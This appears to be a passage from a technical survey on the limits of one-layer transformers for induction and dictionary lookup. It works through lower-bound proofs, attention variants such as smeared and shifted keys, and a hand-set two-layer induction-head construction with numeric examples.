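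The smallest cycle has two points, $a$ and $b$, with an arrow each way. Each token adds an amount to the score for $a$ minus the score for $b$, and the head divides the total by its normalizing sum. That sum is positive, so it doesn't affect which point scores higher. Because the last token is always #, the amount a token adds before the division depends only on the token and its position. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the amounts for the indicators 1 and 2. Let $R$ be the total for all the other tokens when the points come in the order $a, b$, and $S$ the total when they come in the order $b, a$.

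| Input | Correct output | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| a b 1 # | a | $P + R > 0$ |
| a b 2 # | b | $Q + R < 0$ |
| b a 1 # | b | $P + S < 0$ |
| b a 2 # | a | $Q + S > 0$ |

Adding the top and bottom requirements gives $P + Q + R + S > 0$, and adding the middle two gives $P + Q + R + S < 0$, so no choice of weights can satisfy all four requirements. For longer cycles, Tesfaye and colleagues repeatedly replace two successive arrows with a single one until only two are left.

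If the graph has no cycles, one head is enough. The points can then be numbered so that every arrow goes from a lower number to a higher one, so the start of each arrow is its lower-numbered point. The indicator can favor low or high numbers without using the order of the tokens.

Two heads can solve the task for every graph, with an embedding dimension of five and a precision proportional to the logarithm of the number of points. One head favors the first position and the other favors the second. The indicator has no value, but it takes attention away from the unwanted endpoint in the head that favors that endpoint. When the indicator is 2, the attention weights summed over both heads are about 0.69 for the start and 0.75 for the end, so the model chooses the end. A single head cannot reproduce this because the two heads have different normalizing sums.

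The theorem also covers a two-step lookup. In the sequence 1 a 2 b # 2 #, the last # matches the earlier #, which is followed by 2, and the first 2 is followed by b. The extra tokens are the same in every input, so they add only constants and the contradiction remains. In plain induction, the sequence would end with the indicator, so the query would depend on the indicator, and the amount that each token adds could too.

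A different set of four sequences extends the argument to plain induction. All four end in A, so the query is the same.

| Input | Correct output | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A B C D A | B | $U + V > 0$ |
| C B A D A | D | $U' + V < 0$ |
| A D C B A | D | $U + V' < 0$ |
| C D A B A | B | $U' + V' > 0$ |

Here the difference is the score for B minus the score for D. $U$ is the contribution of positions 1, 3 and 5 when positions 1 and 3 hold A and C, and $U'$ is their contribution when positions 1 and 3 hold C and A. $V$ is the contribution of positions 2 and 4 when they hold B and D, and $V'$ is their contribution when they hold D and B. The requirements are again contradictory. The residual stream also carries the last A directly to the output, which adds a constant to the score difference. Multiplying that constant by the normalizing sum gives one term per position, and these terms can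 be included in the same four quantities.

One head with a linear readout therefore cannot do induction even on five tokens, whatever its width and precision. More generally, *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* proves that anything $k$ heads can compute at any width, with $L$ possible outputs, they can also compute with an embedding dimension of at most $kL + 1$. For one head, 65 characters and a fixed last token, the bound is 66, about half the width of the network that Bietti and colleagues trained.

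That network had one head, but its feed-forward layer made the readout nonlinear. Tesfaye and colleagues tested the effect of such a layer on endpoint selection, using graphs with arrows in both directions between every pair of points. A single head with a small feed-forward layer reached near-perfect accuracy with about as many parameters as two heads without one. A nonlinear readout can remove the obstacle on that task, and the theorem for linear readouts doesn't apply to the trained network.

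### What more heads can do

The contradictions above depend on having only one normalizing sum. If a layer has no normalization, extra heads don't help, because their outputs add up to a longer sum of the same kind. Chen and Zou (2024) study this case in *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?*, replacing softmax with $\max(0, z)$, which leaves the weights unnormalized, and using a linear readout.

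In their task, the input is a list of questions and answers with a marker between each question and its answer, followed by one of the questions and the marker. They prove that one layer fails on at least one input, no matter how many heads it has, while two layers with one head each succeed. In their experiments, trained one-layer networks performed about as well as random guessing. The task is closer to a two-step lookup than to plain induction, because the last token is always the marker and the query cannot depend on the question. But the four sequences ending in A show that one layer of this kind of attention cannot do plain induction either, with any number of heads.

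For softmax, the proof by Chen and Zou covers only one head. *The Head Complexity* covers $k$ heads by multiplying the score difference by the normalizing sums of all $k$ heads. The result has the same sign and is a sum of products of $k$ factors, each of which depends on a single token. If the correct answer depends on the parity of $k + 1$ bits (whether the number of 1s is odd), each product leaves out at least one bit. Adding up the products over all inputs, with a plus sign for even parity and a minus sign for odd, therefore gives zero, but a correct network would give a positive total. So $k$ heads cannot compute the parity of $k + 1$ bits. The paper also constructs a layer in which $k$ heads compute the parity of $k$ bits.

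The paper also describes two 2026 results on parity. Hsu proved that the number of heads times the degree of the readout must be at least $n/4$ when the readout is a ratio of polynomials. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga proved that a fixed one-layer softmax transformer cannot compute parity even with a feed-forward network. These bounds don't apply to induction, because parity depends on every token while induction depends on one pair.

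Multiplying out the normalizing sums does give a bound for plain induction when it is combined with the INDEX sequences. With a linear readout, the score for 0 minus the score for 1 is

$$G = c + \sum_{t=1}^{h} \frac{S_A^t + S_B^t}{Z_A^t + Z_B^t},$$

where $c$ comes from the last token through the residual stream. The other symbols are the sums from the INDEX proof, taken for head $t$, except that the readout has reduced each $S$ to a single number.

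1. Multiply $G$ by all $h$ denominators and expand. Every term is a quantity that depends on Alice's string times a quantity that depends on Bob's number.
2. Group the terms by which heads contribute Alice's part and by whose part of the numerator appears. There are $2^h$ sets of heads and two possible owners of the numerator, so at most $2^{h+1}$ products remain.
3. The sign of $G$ is therefore the sign of a dot product $x \cdot y_i$, where $x$ depends on Alice's string, $y_i$ depends on Bob's number $i$, and both vectors have $2^{h+1}$ coordinates.
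4. Suppose Alice has $k > 2^{h+1}$ bits. The vectors $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are then linearly dependent, so $\sum_i c_i y_i = 0$ for some numbers $c_i$ that are not all zero.
5. Choose Alice's string so that the correct answers make $x \cdot y_i$ positive wherever $c_i$ is positive, and negative wherever $c_i$ is negative. Then $\sum_i c_i (x \cdot y_i)$ is positive, but it also equals $x \cdot 0 = 0$.

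It follows that $k \le 2^{h+1}$, and since $n = 2k + 1$,

$$h \ge \log_2 (n-1) - 2 .$$

This bound does not depend on width or precision. A layer with a linear readout needs at least six heads for sequences of 255 tokens and at least 18 for a million, so the bound does not exclude an ordinary layer with dozens of heads. The construction with one head per position uses $n - 1$ heads, far more than the bound requires.

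### Bounds that allow a feed-forward network

A theorem that explained the 55% would have to allow for the 512 hidden units. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*, prove a bound for one softmax layer followed by a feed-forward network. Their tasks ask for a function of $D$ separate minimum values over a sequence of $T$ vectors. One example with $D = 2$ is the largest number in a list plus the smallest. With $D$ heads, the number of parameters needed for an error of $\epsilon$ grows like a fixed power of $1/\epsilon$, whatever the length. With only $s < D$ heads of dimension $d$, it grows at least like $(1/\epsilon)^{\kappa}$, where

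$$\kappa = \frac{T/4 - s - D + 1}{(d+1)s + 1} - 1 .$$

For long sequences, this exponent is proportional to $T$. For one head of dimension 128 and $D = 2$, however, it is positive only when $T$ is more than 528, so the theorem gives no limit at a length of 256. The theorem's tasks also differ from induction, because each minimum is taken over single vectors and does not depend on which vector follows which.

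Tesfaye and colleagues also describe a 2025 theorem by Kozachinskiy and others that small one-layer softmax networks with unlimited precision cannot do function composition or Match3. Match3 asks whether three numbers in a list add up to zero modulo a given number. Both tasks combine more pieces of information than induction does, so the theorem does not settle whether these networks can do induction.

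The accuracy ceiling that Maitra and colleagues give does concern induction. They describe ordinary one-layer attention as having order zero on the key side, meaning that the key at a position has no information about the position before it. Their ceiling for this case is $1/(T-2)$ for a sequence of length $T$, which equals the chance of a blind guess. The token to copy can be at any of the $T-2$ positions from 2 to $T-1$, and if the tokens are random, scores that depend on one token at a time don't help locate it.

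This reasoning assumes that the layer answers by copying from a single position, that the match is equally likely to be anywhere, and that nothing else in the sequence indicates the answer. At $T = 256$, the ceiling is about 0.4%, and the trained network did more than a hundred times better. Its task did not meet these assumptions, because the triggers repeated and their outputs became unusually frequent. The feed-forward layer could also combine what the head had gathered from many positions. The reasoning correctly identifies the information the layer is missing, but the ceiling greatly underestimates what a real one-layer network can do on the trigger task.

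### Whether training found the best weights

Training may also have failed to find the best model the architecture allows. Tesfaye and colleagues study a graph with an arrow each way between every two points, where the best possible accuracy for one head with a linear readout is known to be 75%. Their trained one-head models reached between about 65% and 72%, even when the embedding dimension was much larger than the number of points. With eight points, the best of more than 30 runs got 81 of 112 inputs right, when 84 were possible. They also prove that finding the best one-head model for an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, so no efficient method can always find it unless P = NP.

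A shortfall of a few points would not account for the gap between 55% and 95%. But the trigger task is different, and nobody has proved what the best one-layer network of that size could achieve on it. The two-layer network also had a second feed-forward layer, so the number of attention layers was not the only difference between the networks.

Training more one-layer networks on the same sequences would help separate the causes. If accuracy rose with the number of heads while the feed-forward layer stayed the same, the head count would be part of the explanation. If accuracy rose with the size of the feed-forward layer, the readout would be limiting accuracy. If neither change helped, the most likely causes would be the way the network adds position and token vectors, or the training itself. Training networks with a separate learned vector for every combination of position and token could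 directly test the effect of adding the vectors.

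## Changing the input or the attention rule so that one layer is enough

Induction is hard for one attention layer because the key at a position contains nothing about the preceding token. A very wide layer can make up for this, but a much smaller one is enough if the input or the way a head forms its keys supplies the missing token directly.

### Putting both tokens in one position

Hampe, Strobl and colleagues (2025), in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup*, study how the input format affects a task closely related to induction. The input is a list of argument-result pairs followed by one of the arguments again, and the network must output the matching result. No argument appears in two pairs, and all tokens come from a vocabulary of size $N$. If the list has a pair for every token in the vocabulary, it describes a complete function, and the task is to evaluate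 that function at the last token.

Suppose each position holds a whole pair, with the argument's vector and the result's vector concatenated. One head with an embedding dimension of four and a precision proportional to $\log N$ can then do the task. The construction spaces the tokens evenly around a circle, so token $j$ has coordinates $\cos(2\pi j/N)$ and $\sin(2\pi j/N)$. Queries and keys use the argument's two coordinates, and values use the result's. The dot product of a query and a key is 1 if the tokens match and smaller if they don't.

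With four tokens, tokens 0 to 3 have the coordinates (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Take the list (0, 2), (2, 3), (1, 2), (3, 1), followed by 2. The query is (−1, 0), and its dot products with the four keys are −1, 1, 0 and 0. The head attends to the second pair and returns (0, −1), the coordinates of 3. The last position also matches itself and takes half the attention, but its value is zero, so the construction doubles all values to compensate.

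The proof uses hard attention, which divides the weight equally among the positions with the highest score. Softmax can do the same only if the scores are large, because neighboring tokens are close together on a circle that holds many of them. With 1,000 tokens, the best wrong score is only 0.00001 below the right one. Multiplying the scores by a million raises the gap to 10 and gives the right position about 22,000 times the weight of the best wrong one. With $N$ tokens, the gap shrinks like $1/N^2$, so the extra precision still grows only like $\log N$. Hampe and colleagues also added a second circle, on which the tokens go around 88 times instead of once, and this widened the gap to 0.0077.

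In induction, the argument and the result stand in neighboring positions instead. For that format, Hampe and colleagues adapt the INDEX proof. Alice holds the $N$ results, Bob holds the $N$ arguments in an order of his choice, and the last token is always 0. Bob must name the result that comes after his 0. Alice has $N^N$ possible strings, so her message needs $N \log_2 N$ bits. Simulating the transformer takes at most $3hdp$ bits, where $d$ is the embedding dimension, so

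$$hdp \ge \tfrac{1}{3} N \log_2 N .$$

(Under the previous section's count, which includes the digits before the binary point, the constant would be about 1/4.) The extra factor $\log_2 N$ comes from the larger vocabulary.

The same proof fails when the argument and result of each pair share a position. If Alice has the results and Bob has the arguments, every key and value vector depends on tokens from both, so neither can compute part of the sums alone. If Alice has whole pairs and Bob has the last token, the query depends on Bob's token, so Alice cannot compute her attention weights.

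Some formats other than sharing a position also work. The table shows four ways to write the function with $f(0)=2$, $f(1)=2$, $f(2)=3$ and $f(3)=1$ when the network must evaluate it at 2.

| Input | What links the result 3 to the argument 2 | Is a small layer enough? |
|---|---|---|
| (0,2) (2,3) (1,2) (3,1) 2 | They share a position | Yes |
| 2 2 3 1 2 | The result's place in the list | Yes |
| 0 2 2 3 1 2 3 1 2 | The argument is one position earlier | No |
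| 2 2 2 3 1 | The result's place in the list, but the 2 to look up comes first | No |

The format in the second row is the list lookup that Bhattamishra and colleagues solved with one small layer. Position vectors serve as the arguments, and the query contains the number to look up. In the last row, that number comes first, so neither the query at the last position nor the key at the result contains it. Kozachinskiy proves his bound for inputs like this, with a position number followed by a list of 1s and 2s. Even with unlimited precision, the embedding dimension and the number of hidden units in the output network cannot both grow more slowly than every power of the input length.

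For neighboring positions, Hampe and colleagues also construct a one-layer softmax network of about the size the bound requires, with one head and an embedding dimension of $2N+2$. It adds position vectors to token vectors, as the network of Bietti and colleagues did. Such a network cannot store a token in a coordinate of its own through the values alone, but the construction stores it through the attention weights. Token $r$ gets the score $\ln(r+1)$, which softmax turns into a weight proportional to $r+1$, and each position's value is a 1 in that position's own coordinate. For the tokens 2, 0, 1 the output is

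$$\left(\tfrac{3}{6},\ \tfrac{1}{6},\ \tfrac{2}{6}\right).$$

The residual stream still holds the last token, 1, so the total of 6 can be worked out from that token's share of 2/6, and then so can the other two tokens. A feed-forward network can then look up the answer. The network that Bietti and colleagues trained had 128 dimensions for 256 positions, too few to use this method.

Hampe and colleagues also trained one-layer networks with one head on both formats. With 100 pairs in shared positions and 1,000 possible tokens, networks with 16 or 32 dimensions got more than 99% right. Four dimensions are enough in theory, but networks that small stayed near chance, even when training started from the constructed weights. With neighboring positions, the networks learned little. Their accuracy was about 0.5% at every width, while copying one of the results at random would score about 1.1%. In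 an easier version with 10 pairs and 20 tokens, accuracy rose with width from 13.6% to 21.7%, compared with about 14.5% for random copying.

The lower bound does not fully explain this failure. A list of 100 results from a vocabulary of 1,000 holds about 997 bits, while the message for one head with 16 dimensions and 32-bit numbers can be up to 1,536 bits long. The theorem therefore does not rule out that a network of that width could handle these lists. The network's feed-forward layer, which had only as many hidden units as embedding dimensions, may have been too small to decode them.

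### Adding the previous key

A network that reads ordinary text gets one token per position, so a change of format is rarely an option. The alternative is to change the attention rule. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), the follow-up to the study by Elhage and colleagues, introduced "smeared keys", which replace each key with a mixture of itself and the key one position earlier:

$$k'_j = s\, k_j + (1 - s)\, k_{j-1}, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1 .$$

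Each head learns its own $s$. Apart from an overall scale, this is the same as $k_j + \gamma k_{j-1}$ with $\gamma = (1-s)/s$.

In the sequence ACBDA, the correct prediction is C. In this example, a query and a key score 5 when their tokens match and 0 when they differ.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | C | B | D | A |
| Key contains | A | C + γA | B + γC | D + γB | A + γD |
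| Score with γ = 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Score with γ = 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Score with γ = 2 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Without mixing, the head attends to the As. With $\gamma = 1$, the C gets about a third of the attention, because the As match just as well. With $\gamma = 2$, the C gets 98.7%. A head that uses only the tokens therefore has to give the previous key more weight than the current one, which means $s < 1/2$.

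Smeared keys use the same directions for the current and previous tokens, so a query for a token A matches both positions that hold an A and positions that follow one. The two-layer mechanism can separate these cases. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) writes the second-layer key at position $j$ as $w(z_j) + \Phi_1 w(z_{j-1})$, where $w(z_j)$ is the embedding of the token at $j$ and $\Phi_1$ is the matrix through which the first-layer head passes on the previous token. If $\Phi_1$ moves the copy into directions that ordinary embeddings do not use, a query can match the copied A and ignore positions that only hold an A.

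*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) tested smeared keys in language models. It measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In ordinary models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Ordinary one-layer models never developed much in-context learning, but a one-layer model with smeared keys did. Smeared keys also made models with two or more layers develop it earlier. This is good evidence that the missing token held back the one-layer models, because the change supplied little else. The paper cautions against strong conclusions about large models, which may use other mechanisms too.

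### What happens to the lower bound

Smeared keys avoid the INDEX proof in the same way as a second attention layer does. In the sequence 0 1 0 0 ? 1 ?, the smeared key at position 6 contains both Bob's ? and Alice's bit. Alice would have to send a separate set of sums for each of the $k$ places where Bob might put his ?, so the argument no longer gives a useful bound.

A small network can solve these sequences if each position's key is the previous token's key and its value encodes the current token, because only the position holding the answer then matches the final ?. In a sequence of a million tokens, a score of 18.4 for the match and 0 for everything else gives that position 99% of the attention. The dimension stays constant, and the score needs to grow only like $\log n$. Maitra and colleagues make the same point about their own variant, which they describe as departing from the theorem's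 premise without contradicting the theorem.

Shifting by one position helps only with the token directly after the match. Suppose the task is to output the token two places after the earlier match. Alice and Bob can then use the sequence

$$e_1,\ 0,\ f_1,\ 0,\ e_2,\ 0,\ f_2,\ 0,\ \dots,\ e_k,\ 0,\ f_k,\ 0,\ ?$$

where Bob sets one $e_i$ to ? and the others to 0, and Alice's bits are the $f_i$. A fixed 0 now separates their tokens, so every smeared key depends on at most one of them. The INDEX proof works again with $n = 4k+1$, and one layer with smeared keys needs $hmp$ to grow in proportion to $n$.

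### Subtracting the previous key, and which vectors to change

Maitra and, in a later paper, Maitra and colleagues subtract the previous vector instead of adding it:

$$\hat{k}_j = (1+\gamma)\,k_j - \gamma\, k_{j-1}, \qquad \hat{q}_t = (1+\gamma)\,q_t - \gamma\, q_{t-1} .$$

Both papers borrow the form from physics, where the difference between successive positions corresponds to momentum, and apply it to queries and keys but not to values. The minus sign helps in practice because a head can learn to give a matching token a negative score, say −5. On ACBDA with $\gamma = 1$ and only the keys changed, the scores are then −10, 5, 0, 0 and −10, and the C again gets 98.7% of the attention. The query that attracts the head to a token after an A also drives it away from the As, so the head needs no minimum value of $\gamma$ to prefer the C.

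Changing the query as well can spoil this. The query at the last position becomes $2q_A - q_D$, and the scores are −20, 10, 0, 10 and −25. The C now ties with the D just before the final A. Both score $5\gamma(1+\gamma)$ for every $\gamma$, so the head must use position vectors to break the tie. The token before the last one is irrelevant to the answer, so mixing it into the query only interferes.

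The symmetric version can do induction because its expanded score contains $q_t \cdot k_{j-1}$, which comes from the change to the keys and compares the current token with the one before position $j$. Maitra instead credits the product $q_{t-1} \cdot k_{j-1}$, which is large when the tokens before positions $t$ and $j$ are the same. But a position that matches in both its own token and the preceding one is an earlier A, and its value does not contain the token that came next. In Maitra's experiments, a one-layer network recalled 83.4% of stored associations, compared with 1.2% without the change.

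Maitra and colleagues then trained each variant separately for 3,000 steps on sequences of 14 pairs, using heads of dimension 16 and three random seeds. Chance accuracy was 7.1%. For variants with adjustable strength, they report the best result over the settings they tried.

| Attention rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One ordinary layer | 3.3% |
| Subtract the previous query only | 3.3% |
| Subtract the previous key only | 94.9% |
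| Subtract both, with the same γ | 81.1% |
| Subtract both, with different γ | 87.5% |
| Mix with a plus sign | 42.8% |
| Learn the mixing weights | 100.0% |
| Two ordinary layers | 3.6% |

Changing only the query did not help, as expected, since the keys still lack the preceding token. Changing only the keys worked better than the symmetric version, the paper's main focus, and Maitra and colleagues recommend it when accuracy is the goal. When the weights were learned, the key ended up close to $k_j - 1.04\,k_{j-1}$ and the query barely changed. The fixed formula approaches a plain difference as $\gamma$ grows, which fits the steady rise in the key-only results from 58.9% at $\gamma = 0.5$ to 94.9% at $\gamma = 3$.

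The table shows only how quickly the variants learn under one training setup, not that a shifted key is better than a second layer. The network with two ordinary layers failed to learn the task even after 9,000 steps, although Muşat and colleagues obtained induction heads on a similar task with two attention-only layers of one head each.

In a different experiment, relying on a second layer worked better than the symmetric change. Maitra and colleagues trained 192 networks with 2 to 16 layers, applying the symmetric change at various strengths in every layer. Each sequence contained a random passage of 24 to 48 tokens followed by a repeat. If the length had been fixed, a network could have solved the task by copying from a fixed distance back, without matching tokens. Ordinary networks ($\gamma = 0$) did best at every depth. They reached 99% within 500 steps, while those with $\gamma \ge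 0.5$ leveled off between 88% and 94%.

The networks with $\gamma \ge 0.5$ did use the new route. A linear readout from the stream after the first layer correctly predicted the next token 76% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% at $\gamma = 0$. In networks of up to eight layers, switching off the change in the first layer alone reduced accuracy by 87 percentage points, almost as much as switching it off in every layer. So these networks came to depend on a one-layer method that worked less well than combining two ordinary layers. The experiment did not include the key-only version, which might have done better.

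In a larger network with 12 layers and 91 million parameters, a change of strength 0.8 led to induction in all three runs, after an average of 717 steps. Without the change, induction appeared in two of three runs and took 2,700 steps. The change seems to help when induction is hard to learn with ordinary training and to hinder it otherwise.

### Shifts, convolutions and recurrent layers

Smearing is a special case of mixing each position with its neighbors before attention. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, apply this to values as well as keys, with four learned numbers per head:

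$$\hat{k}_j = \alpha_1 k_j + \alpha_2 k_{j-1}, \qquad \hat{v}_j = \beta_1 v_j + \beta_2 v_{j-1} .$$

Setting $\alpha_1 = 0$, $\alpha_2 = 1$, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$ gives induction, since the head matches on the previous token and returns the current one. The opposite setting returns the token before the match. Pairing the current key with the next position's value would also work for induction, but at the last position that value belongs to the token the model has not yet predicted.

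Xu and colleagues prove that one such head computes the averaging version of induction exactly, including a term that favors recent matches. The two-layer construction of Wang and colleagues only approximates it, because its first-layer head finds the previous token by favoring nearby positions and so gives some attention to other positions. The construction also needs twice the embedding dimension, because the stream must hold the current and previous tokens side by side. Both results assume unlimited precision, so we can't draw conclusions about $hmp$ from them.

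Xu and colleagues trained networks on random sequences, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, in which a repeated token always had the same successor. One ordinary layer struggled to learn the task, while one layer with shifting and two ordinary layers both learned it perfectly. The shifted layer learned much faster than the two-layer network with half as many parameters, and adding ordinary layers up to four did not speed up learning. When the residual stream was cut to eight dimensions, the two-layer network did much worse than the single shifted layer. Shifting made no difference on a control task that required memorizing fixed three-token patterns, so the benefit was specific to looking up associations in the sequence.

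The mechanism adds little overhead. A shifted key depends only on the current token and the one before it, so a model generating text can compute it once and store it in place of the ordinary key. Maitra and colleagues calculate that their variant, which changes queries and keys, needs to store only two extra vectors per layer, however long the text.

A short convolution does the same mixing on the stream. With a window of two positions, it replaces $x_j$ with $x_j + M x_{j-1}$ for a learned matrix $M$. If $M$ moves the previous token into unused directions, the result has the same form as the second-layer key in the two-layer circuit, and an ordinary attention layer can finish the task. The query can then match the previous token without matching the current one, so the As don't compete for attention as they do with smeared keys.

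Recurrent layers, including the state-space layers in some recent language models, can also supply the previous token. They read the sequence from left to right and update a fixed-size state at every step. When a recurrent layer comes before an attention layer, its state only has to store the previous token.

A recurrent layer can do induction without attention if the vocabulary is small. To return the token after the most recent match, it stores the previous token and a table of each symbol's latest successor. The INDEX sequences use three symbols, each with one of three successors or none yet, so the table has $4^3 = 64$ possible contents. With three possibilities for the previous token, the state has 192 possible values and fits in eight bits, whatever the sequence length. A one-layer transformer needs a size proportional to that length for the same task. The INDEX proof does not cover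 the recurrent layer because each step combines the state with the next token, so Bob's `?` can affect how the layer stores Alice's next bit.

The table needs a lot of memory when the vocabulary is large. After reading a pair for every token in a vocabulary of size $N$, the state must distinguish all $N^N$ possible lists of successors, which takes $N \log_2 N$ bits. For 50,000 tokens, that is about 780,000 bits. Attention avoids this because it keeps a key and a value for every position and searches them for each query.

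The simplest arrangement for induction is one step that combines each token with the previous one, followed by one attention layer that searches the whole sequence. The first step can be a change of input format, a shifted key, a convolution or a recurrent layer. In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so combining the tokens requires an additional attention layer.

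## Building a two-layer transformer that does induction

A two-layer transformer can do induction with one head per layer, and its weights are simple enough to set by hand. The first layer copies each token one place forward, and the second matches the current token against the copies.

### Slots and matrices

Suppose the vocabulary has $S$ tokens, each represented by a one-hot vector of length $S$, with a 1 in that token's place and zeros elsewhere. The residual stream at position $i$ has three slots of $S$ coordinates each: $u_i$ for the current token, $z_i$ for the previous token and $o_i$ for the output. The embedding writes the current token's one-hot vector into $u_i$ and leaves the other two slots at zero.

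Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, a study of transformers trained on Markov chains, give a construction of this kind. In the slightly simpler version below, the first-layer scores depend only on distance, and the second-layer scores depend only on tokens:

$$s^{(1)}_{ij} = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } j = i-1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad s^{(2)}_{ij} = \beta\, u_i \cdot z_j .$$

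The first layer's query and key matrices are zero, because the bonus $\alpha$ is added directly to the score. The other matrices, written in blocks of size $S \times S$, are

$$W_O W_V^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ I & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_Q^{(2)} = \beta \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

$$W_O W_V^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ I & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & I \end{pmatrix}.$$

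The first product copies a token from the current-token slot of one position to the previous-token slot of the next position. In the second layer, the query reads the current-token slot and the key reads the previous-token slot. The last product copies the attended token into the output slot, where the readout $U$ gets the prediction. Each identity block $I$ is a sum of outer products, one pairing each token with itself.

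The first position has no previous token, so a start token with zeros in every slot precedes the sequence. Both Edelman and colleagues and Rajaraman and colleagues give matrices without a start token, so the first position can attend only to itself and records its own token as its predecessor. On the sequence ABACA, this creates a false pair AA, and the network predicts A, B and C with probability one third each instead of B and C with probability one half each. One false pair has little effect once there are hundreds of real ones.

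### A run on five tokens

The table shows the network's computation on ABACA with $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 5$. The one-hot vectors for A, B and C are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each list of scores runs from position 0, the start token, to the position in that row.

| Position | Token | Layer-one scores | Previous-token slot | Layer-two scores | Output for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
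| 0 | start | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | A | 10, 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0, 0 |
| 2 | B | 0, 10, 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0 |
| 3 | A | 0, 0, 10, 0 | (0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 5, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0 |
| 4 | C | 0, 0, 0, 10, 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 |
| 5 | A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0 | 0.01, 0.49, 0.49 |

The slot values in the table are rounded. In layer one, each wrong position gets less than 0.005% of the attention, which changes the layer-two scores by less than 0.001.

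The second A, at position 3, matches only position 2, whose previous-token slot contains an A. Position 2 therefore scores 5 and the others score 0, so position 2 gets 98% of the attention and the network predicts B. Position 5 has two matches, at positions 2 and 4, and the head divides its attention equally between B and C.

Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold tokens that have not appeared before. Their layer-two scores are all zero, so the head averages over all positions up to that one, and its output reflects only how often each token has occurred.

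### How large the scores must be

Softmax gives every position some weight, and the total weight of the wrong positions grows with the sequence. With one match among $n$ positions, the right position gets

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + n - 1} .$$

With $\beta = 5$ and $n = 1{,}000$, that is only 13%. Reaching 99% requires $\beta$ of about $\log(99n)$, which is 11.5 for a thousand tokens and 18.4 for a million. Each doubling of the length raises the required $\beta$ by 0.69.

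A network that rounds its answer can use somewhat smaller scores. Yang and colleagues set the gap between the best score and the rest to $\log 8N$, where $N$ is the maximum length. For a million tokens, the gap is 15.9. The right position then gets at least eight ninths of the attention. If the stored values are zeros and ones, the error is at most 1/4, and a small feed-forward layer can round it away.

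The first layer has the same problem if every wrong position scores zero, since $\alpha$ must then also grow like $\log n$. Wang and colleagues avoid this by lowering the score by $r$ for each step back. The wrong positions then have weights proportional to $e^{-r}, e^{-2r}, e^{-3r}, \ldots$ Their combined share never exceeds $e^{-r}$, however long the sequence, so $r = 4.6$ gives the previous token 99% at any length. This works because their attention rule doesn't let a position attend to itself. Under the usual rule, the current position is the nearest one and would get the most weight.

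They prove that a two-layer network with one head per layer and no feed-forward layers can compute the averaging version of induction with an error of at most $C e^{-r}$ at any sequence length. This is consistent with the need for $\beta$ to grow like $\log n$, because their target is itself a softmax average whose sharpness depends on the matrix $W^{\star}$, and the network only has to reproduce that average. For the target to put 99% of its weight on a single match among a million tokens, $W^{\star}$ must already contain entries of about 18.4.

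In the proof by Wang and colleagues, $C$ is twice the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $W^{\star}$, although they call it an absolute constant. It grows as the target gets sharper because the second layer multiplies any error in the previous-token slot by $\beta$. With one-hot tokens and $W^{\star} = \beta I$, their argument gives an error of at most $2\beta e^{-r}$. For $\beta = 18.4$ and an error of 0.01, $r$ must be 8.2, a small increase over the 4.6 needed if $C$ were 1.

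### Choosing the most recent match

On ABACA, the version of the task that asks for the most recent match requires C, while the network above splits its prediction between B and C. To favor later positions, one can subtract $\lambda$ from the second-layer score for each step back from the current position. With $\lambda = 5$ and $\beta$ still at 5, the scores at the last A are −25, −20, −10, −10, 0 and 0. The C at position 4 ties with the final A, because the recency penalty has cancelled its match bonus. With $\beta = 30$ the scores are

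$$-25,\ -20,\ 15,\ -10,\ 25,\ 0,$$

and C gets more than 99.99% of the attention.

The match bonus therefore has to outweigh the recency penalty over the whole sequence. A penalty of 4.6 per step ensures that the latest match gets at least 99% of the weight that goes to matches, even if matches are adjacent. But before the bonus, a match at the beginning then scores about $4.6n$ lower than an unmatched token at the end, so $\beta$ must be a little more than $4.6n$. For a million tokens, that is 4.6 million, about 250,000 times the value needed for averaging.

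A number of that size takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down, so the precision still grows slowly. A standard 32-bit floating-point number is just precise enough, since near 4.6 million its values are half a unit apart. The first layer must also be sharper, because the second layer multiplies the first layer's errors by a much larger $\beta$. If the wrong positions have zero scores, $\alpha$ must be about 32 to keep the disturbance in the second-layer scores below 0.1.

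Yang and colleagues make attention prefer later positions by adding a key coordinate, for which they list two formulas, $j/n$ and $-1/j$. Both work if attention goes entirely to the highest score. With softmax, $j/n$ is much better because it rises by the same amount at every step, whereas $-1/j$ hardly changes late in a long sequence. Between the last two of a million positions, $-1/j$ changes by about $10^{-12}$, so $\beta$ would have to be around $10^{13}$.

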